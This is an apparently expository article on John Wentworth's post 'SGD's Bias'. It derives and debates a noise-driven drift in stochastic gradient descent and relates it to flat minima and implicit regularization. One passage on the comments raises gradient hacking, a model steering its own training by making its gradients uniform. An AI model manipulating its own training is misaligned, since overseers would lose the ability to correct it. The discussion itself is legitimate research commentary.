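# John Wentworth's "SGD's Bias": the claim that gradient noise pushes training toward low-noise regions

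## What the post claims and how it derives it

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss L(θ), which measures how badly it does on the training data. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To lower the loss, each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over all the data would be slow, so SGD estimates it by averaging over a small random batch of examples. The learning rate η scales the step, and the batch size B is the number of examples in each batch.

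A batch's gradient usually differs from the gradient over all the data, and this random difference is called gradient noise. Its size depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ, which can change with the parameters even when the average loss does not. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and two training examples, with a loss of 10 + θ²/2 on the first and 10 − θ²/2 on the second. The average loss is 10 for every θ. The two gradients are +1 and −1 at θ = 1, and +3 and −3 at θ = 3. They average to zero at both points, but the noise is three times as large at θ = 3. With one example per batch and a learning rate of η = 0.1, a step from θ = 1 lands on 0.9 or 1.1, and a step from θ = 3 lands on 2.7 or 3.3.

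The noise covariance Σ(θ) measures this disagreement. For a real network, it is a large matrix containing the variance of the single-example gradient along each parameter and the covariance between each pair of parameters' gradients. In the toy model it is a single number, θ², which equals 1 at the first setting and 9 at the second. Averaging the gradient over B independent examples divides the covariance by B. The toy parameter is also an extreme case of a flat direction, which is one along which the average loss barely changes.

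### The post and its motive

On 18 May 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth posted *SGD's Bias* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The post's central claim is that gradient noise varies across parameter space, and that this variation causes a drift toward regions with less noise, in addition to the drift caused by the loss. In the toy model, this drift is toward θ = 0, where the two gradients agree, even though the average loss is no lower there.

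Wentworth started from the common hypothesis that SGD is inherently biased towards models that are simpler or that generalise better, meaning they do well on data outside the training set. He contrasted this with roughly the opposite view, which he associated with *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021). On that view, the bias towards simple functions comes mostly from the network's architecture and random starting point, and the training algorithm adds little.

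He also had a rough intuition for why SGD might have such a bias. A sub-structure of the network that helps only sometimes will tend to disappear when it is not helping, while a consistently useful one will survive. Wentworth compared this to "modularly varying goals", a theory in evolutionary biology that environments which change one module at a time select for organisms with modular parts. The post does not work out how this intuition about which structures survive relates to the derivation about noise. A link is plausible, since a structure that matters for only some examples should receive gradients that differ between examples.

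### SGD as Brownian motion

The derivation has two stages. Wentworth first approximates SGD as Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Each SGD step uses an average of roughly independent gradients, so the sum of several steps is approximately normally distributed. Brownian motion accumulates small, independent, normally distributed changes.

One step has mean −η∇L(θ) and covariance η²Σ(θ)/B. Count each step as an amount of time η. A unit of time then contains 1/η steps, and if θ moves little meanwhile, their means add up to −∇L and their covariances to ηΣ/B. In the limit of small steps this gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation for continuous motion with a steady push and a random push:

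dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηΣ(θ)/B) dW(t)

Here W is standard Brownian motion and the square root is a matrix square root. The first term is ordinary descent on the loss. The second is the batch noise, which depends on θ because Σ does.

Wentworth's post makes an error here in the time per step. It counts each step as time η/n, where n is the batch size, with mean −(η/n)∇L and covariance (η/n)²Σ. But the update rule it starts from averages the gradients, and an average of n gradients has the same mean as one of them, so the time per step should be η. The SDE is still correct, because the post's mean, covariance and time per step are all too small by a factor of n, and dividing covariance by time gives ηΣ/n either way. Only the conversion from time back to training steps changes. In the standard form of the equation, which *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) also uses, time is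 the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

Assuming that the noise is normal seems to introduce little error. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (2021), Li, Malladi and Arora trained an image classifier with ordinary SGD, and again with full gradients plus artificial normal noise of matching covariance. Test accuracy was 89.4% with SGD and 89.3% with the artificial noise, compared with 75.5% with full gradients and no noise.

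The move to continuous time is less well justified. According to Li and colleagues, existing proofs that SGD tracks the SDE required learning rates far smaller than those used in practice. They therefore built a simulation that moves gradually from SGD toward the SDE, and test accuracy for standard vision networks stayed about the same throughout. This supports the SDE as a working model, though test accuracy is a coarse check of whether the two processes move through the same parts of parameter space.

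Later work has been more critical of how the SDE treats finite steps. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, expanded the exact update and found a term that the SDE omits, of the same order in η as the diffusion term it keeps. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) retains the SDE's noise term but adds finite-step terms that change how the spread of the parameters evolves. The omission Ignashin and colleagues found matters less for Wentworth's purpose, because the missing term contains the square of the average loss gradient and so shrinks as that gradient approaches zero.

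### Where the second drift comes from

For the second stage, Wentworth uses the example of a grain of pollen in water that is hotter on one side. Molecules in the hot water hit the grain harder, so it moves quickly until it happens to enter cooler water, where it moves slowly and takes longer to leave. It therefore spends more of its time in the cool region, which Wentworth describes as a tendency to drift down the noise gradient. The physics of this example is more complicated than he suggests, as a commenter soon objected. The post also illustrates the point with a simulated path that has no explicit drift and whose variance grows with distance from the origin. The path stays near the origin most of the time and tends to return fairly quickly when it leaves.

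The toy model behaves similarly. If θ starts at 3, with η = 0.1 and one example per batch, each step multiplies θ by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. One step of each kind, in either order, leaves θ at 3 × 1.1 × 0.9 = 2.97. Typical runs therefore move toward zero, even though the average over all possible runs stays at 3.

To get a formula, Wentworth turns from single paths to the probability density p of finding the moving point at each position. For motion with drift μ and diffusion matrix D, which sets how fast the noise spreads the point in each direction, the density changes according to the Fokker–Planck equation:

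∂p/∂t = ∇·[−μp + ∇·(Dp)]

The symbol ∇· is the divergence. Applied to a flow, it measures how much more leaves a point than arrives. Applied to a matrix such as Dp, it gives a vector that collects the rates of change of the entries. The bracket is the flow of probability with its sign reversed, and the step that matters is the product rule inside it:

∇·(Dp) = (∇·D)p + D∇p

Putting this back gives

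∂p/∂t = ∇·[(−μ + ∇·D)p + D∇p]

The last term, D∇p, is ordinary diffusion from where p is high to where it is low. The other new term, ∇·D, multiplies p just as −μ does, so −∇·D acts as an added drift. If the noise is the same everywhere, D is constant and this added drift is zero.

Wentworth's worked example is D = y₁I, the identity matrix scaled by the first coordinate of the position. The noise is then equal in all directions and grows steadily along y₁. The divergence of D is (1, 0, 0, …), so the induced drift is (−1, 0, 0, …). It is a constant push toward smaller y₁, which is to say toward less noise. (The example makes sense only for positive y₁, because a diffusion rate cannot be negative.)

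What remains is substitution. In the post's notation the random term of a general motion is √(2D) dW, and in the SDE for SGD it is √(ηΣ/B) dW. Hence D = ηΣ/(2B), and the second drift, here the noise-gradient drift, is

−(η/2B) ∇·Σ(θ)

An early comment by adamShimi quotes this formula without the ½, so Wentworth probably corrected the post later. The ½ is correct because the noise term determines 2D, while the drift depends on D.

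The derivation is conventional. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) also matches the mean and covariance of one SGD step to an SDE, then derives the Fokker–Planck equation. *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (2021) separately supports the coefficient in the special case where noise is equally strong in every direction, Σ = β(θ)I. There the two drifts combine into descent on L + ηβ/(2B), the ordinary loss plus a small penalty on noise. This is a useful way to read Wentworth's result, but it doesn't hold in general, because when the noise differs by direction, ∇·Σ need not be the gradient of any penalty.

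This argument depends on Σ changing with θ in real networks. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) reports a direct check on two image networks, a plain convolutional one and a ResNet. The experimenters trained each network to convergence, then computed the gradient covariance at points around the minimum. The total variance was roughly a quadratic function of distance from the minimum, like the noise in the toy model.

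### How large the drift is

The loss slope and the noise-gradient drift can be compared directly because they appear in the same equation in the same units. If η = 0.1, B = 100 and ∇·Σ is 1 along some direction, the noise-gradient drift is 0.1/200 = 0.0005. An opposing loss slope steeper than 0.0005 outweighs it, and an opposing slope of 0.01 is twenty times as strong. With a single example per batch, the drift would be 0.05. The drift is proportional to η/B, so large batches nearly remove it.

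In a sharp direction, where the loss curves steeply upward, the drift can do little more than move the resting point. If the curvature is 1, the loss slope at a distance x from the bottom is x, and the slope and the drift balance at x = 0.0005. If the curvature is 0.0001, they balance at x = 5, provided that ∇·Σ keeps its value over that distance. The noise-gradient drift therefore matters mainly along flat directions. Wentworth does not use that phrase in the post, but his formula has visible consequences only if such directions exist.

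The parameters can also drift farthest there. In the analysis by Ignashin and colleagues, the spread of the parameters around a low point levels off along sharp directions but keeps growing along nearly flat ones, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They observed both behaviors in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

Even where the loss is perfectly flat, the drift is slow. At 0.0005 per unit of time, it takes 2,000 units to move the parameter a distance of 1, which is 20,000 training steps at 0.1 units per step. Over the same period, the noise scatters the parameter by a standard deviation of about 1.4, if Σ stays around 1. This scatter would easily hide the drift in a single run, but the drift would show up as a shift in where many runs end up, or after very long training.

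### What Wentworth left open

Wentworth wrote that he had little theory or evidence about what the bias pushes toward, other than "regions of low gradient noise", and he hoped that an explicit formula would help people to investigate. Low gradient noise means that the training examples would change the parameters in similar ways. It does not by itself mean that the model is simple or that it generalises, which were the properties in the post's opening hypothesis.

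In the comments, adamShimi asked whether the formula means that SGD is biased toward points where the sampled gradients vary less, and Wentworth confirmed that it does. adamShimi then related this to gradient hacking, the idea that a model might act to steer its own training. In one strong form of gradient hacking, the model would make its gradient nearly the same on every example. SGD might favour this, if it is possible at all.

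Wentworth suspected that the drift pushes toward models "with a modular structure reflecting the modularity structure of the environment", and he gave this as his main reason for being interested. If he is right, a network trained on data from a world of largely separate parts should itself contain largely separate parts that correspond to them. The post does not derive modularity from −(η/2B)∇·Σ or report any experiment that tests for it.

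## Does uneven noise really produce a drift? Mathematics and physical examples

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, challenged the pollen example in a comment on Wentworth's post. He agreed that a temperature difference makes particles gather on the cooler side, but he believed that a difference in diffusion rate with any other cause would not. His example was a room containing a big pile of rocks. Air molecules deep in the gaps between the rocks cannot easily get out, so Wentworth's reasoning suggests that the air there should be denser. It is not. At constant temperature, thermodynamics requires the same density in the gaps as in the open room. Byrnes also asked whether anyone else had made Wentworth's claim, or had experimental evidence for it. (Daniel Roberts had in fact stated earlier that SGD noise causes a drift.)

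In *Drift without flux*, Lançon, Batrouni and colleagues studied a close physical counterpart of the rock pile. They watched microscopic plastic spheres in water at a uniform temperature, between a flat disc and a curved lens. The gap widened away from the centre, and the spheres diffused faster where it was wider. Over a week or more, they saw no difference in concentration between the narrow and wide parts.

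Wentworth replied with a simpler model, a random walk along a row of numbered states. The walker leaves state k at a rate λ(k) and is equally likely to go up or down. If p(k) is the long-run probability of state k, the traffic from k to k−1 is ½p(k)λ(k), and the traffic from k−1 to k is ½p(k−1)λ(k−1). With walls at both ends, the walk settles into a steady state where the two are equal:

p(k)λ(k) = p(k−1)λ(k−1)

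The probability that the walker is in a given state is therefore inversely proportional to the rate at which it leaves that state. Suppose there are ten states, and the walker leaves five of them four times as fast as the other five. It spends 80% of its time in the five it leaves more slowly, although nothing pushes it toward them.

The rock pile is different because a narrow gap slows molecules equally in both directions. As Wentworth put it, they enter the pile no faster than they leave. In the equivalent random walk, each passage between two states would have the same rate in both directions, making every state equally likely. A temperature difference breaks the symmetry because hot molecules enter a cold region faster than cold ones leave it.

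Byrnes said this made sense. Molecules carry their speed from their last collision, so those arriving from the hot side are faster. But at uniform temperature, as many molecules travel along any path as along its reverse. This resolved the disagreement about air. Byrnes did not say whether he now accepted the claim about SGD, and Wentworth offered no experimental evidence for it.

Byrnes had also raised the example of a circuit made of a diode and a resistor, whose voltage averages zero even though it fluctuates more on one side of zero. He later dropped the example as a distraction. Another commenter offered a better analogy, fish that swim faster in sunlight and so end up in the shade. *Effects of shady environments on fish collective behavior* reports a similar pattern in silver carp, which swim much more slowly in shade and tend to stay there by day, though the preference varied between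 ponds.

### Where in the step the noise is read

In his first comment, Byrnes speculated that it might matter whether one evaluates the noise at the start of a random step or at its destination. It does matter, because when the diffusion rate D varies with position x, the length of a random step, √(2DΔt), depends on where one evaluates D. The Itô rule uses the value of D at the start of the step, the Stratonovich rule uses the value in the middle, and the Klimontovich rule uses the value at the end.

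Lançon and colleagues put all three rules into one formula, with α = 0 for the start, ½ for the middle and 1 for the end. If no outside force acts, the flow of probability is

J = −(1−α) p dD/dx − D dp/dx

Between reflecting walls, the steady-state flow is zero, so p is proportional to 1/D^(1−α). If D is 1 in one half of a box and 4 in the other, the start rule makes the density four times as high in the low-noise half, which therefore holds 80% of the probability.

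| Where D is read | Rule | Average motion per unit time | Steady density | Share in the low-noise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of step | Itô | 0 | ∝ 1/D | 80% |
| Middle of step | Stratonovich | ½ dD/dx | ∝ 1/√D | 67% |
| End of step | Klimontovich | dD/dx | uniform | 50% |

Under the end rule, particles reaching a point from the left and from the right take steps of equal length. If they start out evenly spread, equal numbers cross any line in each direction. Under the start rule, particles from the noisier side take longer steps, so more cross toward the quiet side than away from it.

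The average motion in the table is never toward low noise. Under the end rule, it is toward high noise, as Lançon and colleagues observed. Individual spheres drifted toward the wider part of the gap at about the predicted rate. The concentration stayed even, even though an outward flow at that rate would have emptied the microscope's field of view in less than a day.

The end rule suits these spheres because they are in thermal equilibrium. Ayala, Dirr and colleagues (2025) show in *Reversibility, covariance and coarse-graining for Langevin dynamics* that, in one dimension, the end rule is the only one of the three rules that preserves equilibrium no matter how the noise varies. In higher dimensions, even the end rule preserves equilibrium only if the noise meets extra conditions.

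The diffusion rate alone does not determine which prediction is right. Tupper and Yang (2012), in *A Paradox of State-Dependent Diffusion and How to Resolve It*, simulated a particle bouncing among fixed discs in a box. In two arrangements of the discs, the particle diffused twice as fast in the right half of the box as in the left. In one, it spent almost equal time in each half, with a right-to-left ratio of 0.99. In the other, where the discs left only half as much free space on the right as on the left, the ratio was 0.50, as the start rule predicts.

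There is no such doubt about SGD, because its update rule is known exactly. The algorithm computes a batch gradient at the current parameters and then moves, so the noise in each step depends on the parameters before the step. Bianucci and Mannella (2026), in *Itô versus Stratonovich for shot noise with state-dependent amplitude*, give the textbook criterion that the Itô rule applies when each random increment is independent of what comes before it, and the Stratonovich rule applies when the model simplifies a physical noise that persists for a short time. Independently drawn batches meet the Itô condition. *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) also proves that SGD approximates an Itô process, without assuming that the gradient noise is normally distributed.

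Wentworth's derivation uses the Itô version of the Fokker–Planck equation, so his formula has the right coefficient. The middle rule would have halved the noise-gradient drift, and the end rule would have removed it. Byrnes's rock pile is a correct example of a system without the effect, but it is not evidence against the effect in SGD.

For Brownian motion, changing from one rule to another is equivalent to adding a drift term, but Bianucci and Mannella show that this equivalence fails when each random kick has a finite size. In the toy model with gradients +θ and −θ, SGD multiplies θ by 1+η or 1−η. The finite-kick counterpart of the Stratonovich rule multiplies it by e^η or e^(−η), so θ can never reach or cross zero. At η = 0.1, the SGD factors are 1.1 and 0.9, close to the counterpart's 1.105 and 0.905. At η = 1, however, half of all SGD steps land exactly on zero, and larger learning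 rates carry θ across it, which no smooth drift can describe.

### Two meanings of drift

"Drift" can mean the average movement of a single run or the flow of probability over many runs, and in SGD the two differ. The average step is −η∇L(θ), which is zero where the loss is flat, however unevenly the noise is distributed. But if many runs start evenly spread over a flat region, more of them move from noisy places to quiet ones than the other way.

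In his reply to Byrnes, Wentworth suggested that a system with uneven noise has no drift on average but is more likely than not to drift one way. He compared it to a bettor who maximises expected winnings over repeated independent bets. The bettor eventually loses everything with probability 1, yet the expected winnings grow without limit because a tiny chance of an enormous fortune dominates the average.

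The equation dY = σY dW makes the comparison precise. It has no drift term, and its noise is proportional to Y. Its solution is

Y(t) = Y(0) exp(σW(t) − σ²t/2)

The mean of Y stays at Y(0) forever. The median is Y(0)e^(−σ²t/2), which falls toward zero.

The toy model, in which each step multiplies θ by 1.1 or 0.9, is a discrete version of this equation. After 1,000 steps from θ = 3, the median is about 0.02. About one run in twenty ends above 3, but their values are large enough to keep the mean at 3.

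This example also shows that the noise-gradient drift is not the speed of a typical run. Here D = σ²Y²/2, so the formula −dD/dY gives −σ²Y. If all runs start from the same point, the median moves at half that speed, the peak of the distribution moves at one and a half times that speed, and the mean does not move. The formula gives exactly the flow per unit of probability where the density is locally uniform. Wentworth proposed checking for drift in this setting, by starting from a uniform distribution and seeing which way probability flows.

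On an unbounded flat stretch, averaging the final parameters of many runs would not reveal the effect. Detecting it would require looking at the median or counting the runs that end in low-noise regions. In a box, the mean can move too, because the walls cut off the long excursions that would otherwise keep it in place. The earlier estimate of 20,000 steps to cover a distance of 1 gives only a rough scale.

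### Is SGD close enough to Brownian motion?

All of this treats SGD as Brownian motion, with the noise level evaluated at the start of each step. A LessWrong user tried to test a similar model numerically, with one parameter and two training examples. The model treated probability as a fluid driven by the slope of the loss and the variance of the gradient. Its predictions matched 1,000 simulated runs when there was no noise, and its predicted spread also matched when the noise was the same everywhere. In another case, the noise varied with the parameter, and the calculated distribution moved to the bottom of a valley and stayed spread out there.

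The calculation broke down on the system the author set out to study, which has two valleys and noise that vanishes at the bottom of only one. The author attributed the instability to rapid changes in the gradient variance, and found that high learning rates also broke the model. The formula for the final distribution has a related problem. It divides by the variance, so it fails where the variance is zero.

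The model also contains an error. Its flow, derived by analogy with heat, includes only half of the correct noise-gradient drift. This is the Stratonovich version, which would put 67% of the probability in the quiet half of the box instead of 80%. The successful comparisons could not expose the error because the two versions are identical when noise is absent or constant. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the drift, and its failure on the two-valley system is numerical and does not count against Wentworth's claim.

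Ignashin and colleagues avoid the continuous approximation. They start with an exact rule for the probability density after one more step, which adds up every starting point and every batch that could lead to a given θ. They then expand this rule in powers of the learning rate. In one dimension, with primes for derivatives, the result is

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + η(L′pₙ)′ + (η²/2)[(Σ/B + L′²)pₙ]″ + terms of order η³

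The SDE lacks the L′² term. This term appears because the spread of a step depends on the average squared gradient, which is the variance plus the square of the mean.

The omission can change whether the predicted spread settles to a finite value. Ignashin and colleagues consider a valley whose average curvature is λ, while the curvature on individual batches varies around λ with variance Γ. SGD settles to a finite spread only if ηΓ < λ(2 − ηλ), whereas the SDE requires only ηΓ < 2λ. With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.5, the SDE predicts a stable distribution, but the variance under SGD eventually grows by about 12.5% per step. With η = 0.1, the limit on Γ is 19 for SGD and 20 for the SDE, so the disagreement is much smaller.

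Their measurements on a language model with 6.6 million parameters follow the same pattern. They started 50 runs from one trained point and measured the spread along the 20 sharpest directions they could find. At a learning rate of 0.001, the SDE's prediction was within 3% of the discrete prediction. At 0.01, the SDE's prediction was about 23% below the measured spread.

### What is left where the loss is nearly flat

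The missing term, L′², has little effect where the average gradient is small, which is where the noise-gradient drift matters most. The product rule that produced Wentworth's drift turns L′² into an extra drift of −ηL′L″, which is equivalent to multiplying the loss slope by 1 + ηL″. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001, the slope changes by only one part in 100,000. In many dimensions too, every part of the extra drift contains the average gradient as a factor, so it vanishes where that gradient is zero. The noise-gradient drift, −(η/2B)Σ′ in one dimension, has no such factor and remains unchanged. The remaining corrections are of higher order in η.

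The steady state may not carry over to training, because the 80% figure depends on reflecting walls and a flat direction has none. Ignashin and colleagues looked for a steady state in two models small enough to compute the full Hessian: an image classifier with 386 parameters and a language model with about 960. They trained each model, refined it with full gradients, and then started many SGD runs from the same point. Most directions were nearly flat, and along these the runs were still spreading when the experiment ended. The larger model didn't test this, because the measurements there covered only sharp directions.

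Even a slight curvature can eventually produce a steady state. In the earlier example with η = 0.1, B = 100 and a curvature of 0.0001, the loss slope and the noise-gradient drift balanced at a distance of 5 from the bottom of the valley. If Σ is 10 at the bottom and rises by 1 per unit of distance, the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation peaks at this balance point, on the quieter side. The mean stays at the bottom of the valley, and about 59% of the probability lies on the quieter side. The standard deviation is about 7, so the shift is modest compared with the scatter. The distribution also takes on the order of 100,000 steps to settle, so a real training run could end first.

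Noise also tends to be weak along flat directions. Ignashin and colleagues found that the variance of the noise in a direction was roughly proportional to the curvature of the loss in that direction. The toy model has strong noise on a perfectly flat loss, so it is an unusually favourable case for seeing the drift.

Finally, most training shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass instead of drawing batches independently, which creates correlations between steps. When Ignashin and colleagues switched their image classifier to this kind of shuffling, the spread between runs fell sharply. The usual Brownian model leaves out these correlations, but they don't necessarily remove the pull toward low noise. With shuffling, each pass in the toy model uses both examples once, so every run shrinks by 1% per pass, and the mean falls along with the median.

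## How the claim relates to flat minima and other theories of SGD noise

Jonathan Uesato, another commenter on the post, asked how Wentworth's drift relates to research on flat minima and on implicit gradient regularization. Flat minima are low-loss points around which the loss rises slowly. Many researchers think that SGD favours them and that they generalise better than sharp minima, around which the loss rises steeply. Implicit gradient regularization is the finding that gradient descent in finite steps behaves like smooth descent on a slightly altered loss. Uesato noted that this theory starts from step size rather than sampling noise, but thought the two might be connected.

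Wentworth replied that flat minima are "a different thing". As he understood it, training tends to end in flat minima because gradient descent converges poorly to sharp ones, and noise has little to do with it. He added that a flat basin takes up more of parameter space, so training is more likely to start in one or reach one by chance. He warned that he had not read the papers and could easily be wrong.

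The mechanism he described exists. Around a minimum with curvature λ, each full-gradient step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.1, gradient descent moves away from any minimum with a curvature above 20, even without noise. But other explanations of flat minima depend on noise, and some overlap with Wentworth's formula.

### The penalty from finite steps

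For full-batch descent with learning rate η, implicit gradient regularization replaces the loss L with L + (η/4)|∇L|². Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended this to SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, considering one pass through the data, in which SGD uses each example once. Each step shifts the point where SGD computes later gradients. If batch k comes before batch j, the shift from batch k contributes η²hⱼgₖ to the final position, where g is a batch's gradient and h is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

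Over all possible orders, each pair of different batches contributes equally, but no batch pairs with itself. The missing terms hₖgₖ equal ½∇|gₖ|², and they produce a penalty on the squared batch gradients. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, the average final position follows smooth descent on

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) tr Σ

Here tr Σ, the trace of the noise covariance, is the variance of the single-example gradient summed over all parameters. In the toy model it is θ², so the noise penalty is ηθ²/4. At η = 0.1, gradient descent on this penalty gives the same 1% shrinkage per pass found earlier.

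Roberts described a similar penalty in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error* (2021), first presented at a workshop in 2018. Roberts compared two SGD steps on separate half-batches of N/2 examples with two steps on the full batch of N. In the full-batch case, the same examples determine both steps, so the second gradient is correlated with the first step. Averaged over random datasets, this correlation pushes full-batch descent toward higher tr Σ. Adding (η/4N) tr Σ to the full-batch loss makes the two methods agree, up to terms of order η³.

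In this comparison, the average of the two SGD steps contains no tr Σ term, so the bias is in full-batch descent, not SGD. This agrees with the earlier result that independently drawn batches leave the mean where ordinary descent would put it. Even so, this comparison is the basis for Roberts's statement that SGD noise causes a drift.

Roberts also connected gradient noise to generalisation, a link Wentworth had left open. After one full-batch step on N fresh examples, the gap between test loss and training loss grows on average by η tr Σ/N. Low noise therefore slows overfitting, at least at first. Once the network fits its training data better than other data, the gap also depends on how much the average training and test gradients differ. Roberts reported no experiments.

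### How much the two drifts have in common

Wentworth's formula contains ∇·Σ, while the finite-step penalty contains ∇tr Σ. To relate them, let g and h now be the gradient and Hessian of a single example. Each entry of Σ is the covariance of two components of g. Taking the divergence means differentiating these products, and the product rule gives two terms:

∇·Σ = ½∇tr Σ + Cov(g, tr h)

The covariance term is nonzero if examples that pull the parameters in a particular direction also tend to have more strongly curved losses. Multiplying by −η/2B gives Wentworth's drift:

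−(η/2B)∇·Σ = −(η/4B)∇tr Σ − (η/2B)Cov(g, tr h)

The ∇tr Σ term is exactly the drift from the noise penalty of Smith and colleagues. The covariance term is extra, and it can be large or zero:

- In the one-parameter toy model, the two terms are equal, so Wentworth's drift is twice the finite-step drift.
- With two parameters and losses of 10 ± (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2, Wentworth's drift is three times the finite-step drift.
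- With losses of 10 ± (θ₁² − θ₂²)/2, the covariance term vanishes and the two drifts are identical.
- If the noise is equally strong in all d directions, ∇tr Σ is d times ∇·Σ. The finite-step drift is then d/2 times Wentworth's, or 500,000 times for a million parameters.

Even where the formulas agree, Smith and colleagues' penalty shifts the mean of many shuffled runs, while Wentworth's term describes a flow of probability when batches are drawn independently. With shuffling, each example contributes once per pass, so the noise cancels to first order in the learning rate η. The remaining spread and the penalty's effect are both of order η².

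Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on a Wide-ResNet, an image-classification network, using the CIFAR-10 dataset. A small learning rate of 1/512 gave worse test accuracy than a larger one, but adding the penalty to the loss recovered most of the difference. The best strength for the added penalty was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate for ordinary training. We would expect this if the penalty explains why large learning rates help.

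In a second experiment, they took n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. To first order in the combined step size, this has the same SDE as ordinary SGD, and therefore the same noise-gradient drift, but its finite-step penalty is n times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with n = 1 to 88.8% with n = 16. If the noise-gradient drift were the main reason SGD generalises well, accuracy should have changed little. This is evidence against that explanation for this network, but not against the drift itself, especially as the experiment used shuffled data.

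The theory behind the penalty requires the learning rate multiplied by the number of batches per pass to be small. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, this product is about 24. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the approximation is extreme, so the experiments support their claim more than the derivation does.

### Noise that grows with the loss

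Other theories keep the SDE but make specific assumptions about the noise. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, studied the squared-error loss. Under this loss, an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. They assumed that the squared errors are uncorrelated with the output gradients across examples, and obtained an approximation for the noise near a minimum:

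Σ(θ) ≈ 2L(θ)H

where H is the Hessian of the average loss at that minimum. The noise is proportional to the loss, strongest in sharp directions and absent in perfectly flat ones. In two image classifiers, they found that the total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training.

With this Σ, Wentworth's drift becomes −(η/B)H∇L. It adds to ordinary descent, multiplying the loss slope by 1 + ηλ/B in a direction with curvature λ. Stable training requires ηλ to be below about 2, so with batches of 100 the increase is at most about 2%. The drift vanishes along flat directions, where it would otherwise matter most. Under this approximation, then, the drift has little effect, although real networks keep some noise along flat directions, as the spreading runs described earlier show.

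The same theory allows a direct check of Wentworth's coefficient in a small model. For linear regression with one parameter, it predicts a long-run density proportional to L^(−φ), with φ = 1 + B/(ηλ). The B/(ηλ) term comes from ordinary descent, and the 1 comes from the noise-gradient drift. Mori and colleagues estimated φ from 10,000 samples of the parameter for each setting, using several batch sizes and three learning rates. The estimates agreed fairly well with the prediction, with a small deviation at η = 1.

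Their main result concerns escape from one valley to another. When they rescaled time by the loss, SGD became descent on log L with constant noise. The chance of escape therefore depends on the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the minimum, and not on the difference. The escape rate is proportional to

(L_barrier/L_min)^−(B/(ηλ) + 1 − n/2)

where λ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and n is the number of sharp directions. Suppose that B/(ηλ) = 10 and n = 2, which makes the exponent −10. Climbing from a loss of 0.1 to 0.2 gives a factor of about 0.001, while climbing from 1.0 to 1.1 gives about 0.39, although both barriers have the same height. Doubling λ changes the exponent to −5 and raises the first factor to about 0.03.

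In this theory, noise therefore makes SGD leave sharp minima sooner than flat ones, which contradicts the part of Wentworth's reply that played down noise. To test the theory, Mori and colleagues measured how long a small digit classifier took to reach a given loss. The times followed the predicted power law with n = 9. The researchers chose this value to fit the data, but it is close to their separate estimate of about 10.

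### A preference for flatness without uneven noise

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, separated the two ideas more cleanly. They modelled a valley with the loss L(x, y) = ½λ(x)y². The loss is zero everywhere along the floor, y = 0, but the walls are steeper at some values of x than at others. In their simplest version, the noise has a diffusion rate κ times as high across the valley as along it, but it is the same at every point, so Wentworth's drift is exactly zero.

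SGD still favours the flatter parts. Noise across the valley keeps pushing the parameters up the walls, where the loss slopes toward places with less steep walls, so each excursion moves the parameters slightly in that direction. In the long run, the density along the floor is proportional to λ^(−(κ−1)/2). With κ = 3, a place where λ = 1 has four times the density of a place where λ = 4. The flatter place is also twice as wide, so it holds eight times the probability per unit length of valley. The factor of two is Wentworth's point about flat basins taking up more space. The factor of four comes from the noise, but not from differences in noise between places.

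Yang and colleagues also studied a more realistic version in which the noise depends on the Hessian and the valley floor slopes slightly. The lowest point is at x = 0, where the curvature across the valley is 8, and the flattest points are at x = ±1, where the curvature is 7. With weak noise, SGD settled at the lowest point. Above a threshold set by the learning rate and the noise strength, it moved toward the flatter points, and with very strong noise it diverged.

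In this version, the noise does weaken toward the flatter places, so Wentworth's formula also gives a push in that direction. But much of that push comes from the correlation between noise along the valley and noise across it, and ordinary diffusion cancels this part when one averages over y, as Yang and colleagues did. The remaining push comes from variation in the strength of the noise along the valley, and that noise tends to be weak.

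The finite-step penalty is more closely related to this mechanism. Suppose the valley floor has a constant loss L₀ > 0 and Σ = 2LH holds throughout the valley, but H now varies along it. The repeated excursions up the walls then produce an average push of (ηL₀/2B)λ′(x) toward lower curvature. On the floor, tr Σ = 2L₀λ(x), so descent on the penalty (η/4B) tr Σ gives the same push. SGD with independently drawn batches can therefore behave as though it had the tr Σ penalty, even though the penalty does not appear in its average step.

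Low noise and flatness coincide here too, because at a fixed loss tr Σ is proportional to tr H, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the network fits every example perfectly, both the loss and the noise are zero, so none of these noise effects can favour one such solution over another. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, restored the noise by randomly perturbing the training labels at every step. Near a perfect fit, SGD then behaved as if it had a penalty on the squared gradients of the network's output, which also measure curvature there. They showed that this favours "simple" models in three simple settings, as Wentworth's opening hypothesis would suggest.

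### Low noise without flatness

The minima with the least noise can also be sharper than the others. In *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) built a loss with two flatter and two sharper minima, in which the noise vanishes only at the sharper ones. They ran SGD 2,000 times, and every run ended at a sharper minimum, even though many started near a flatter one.

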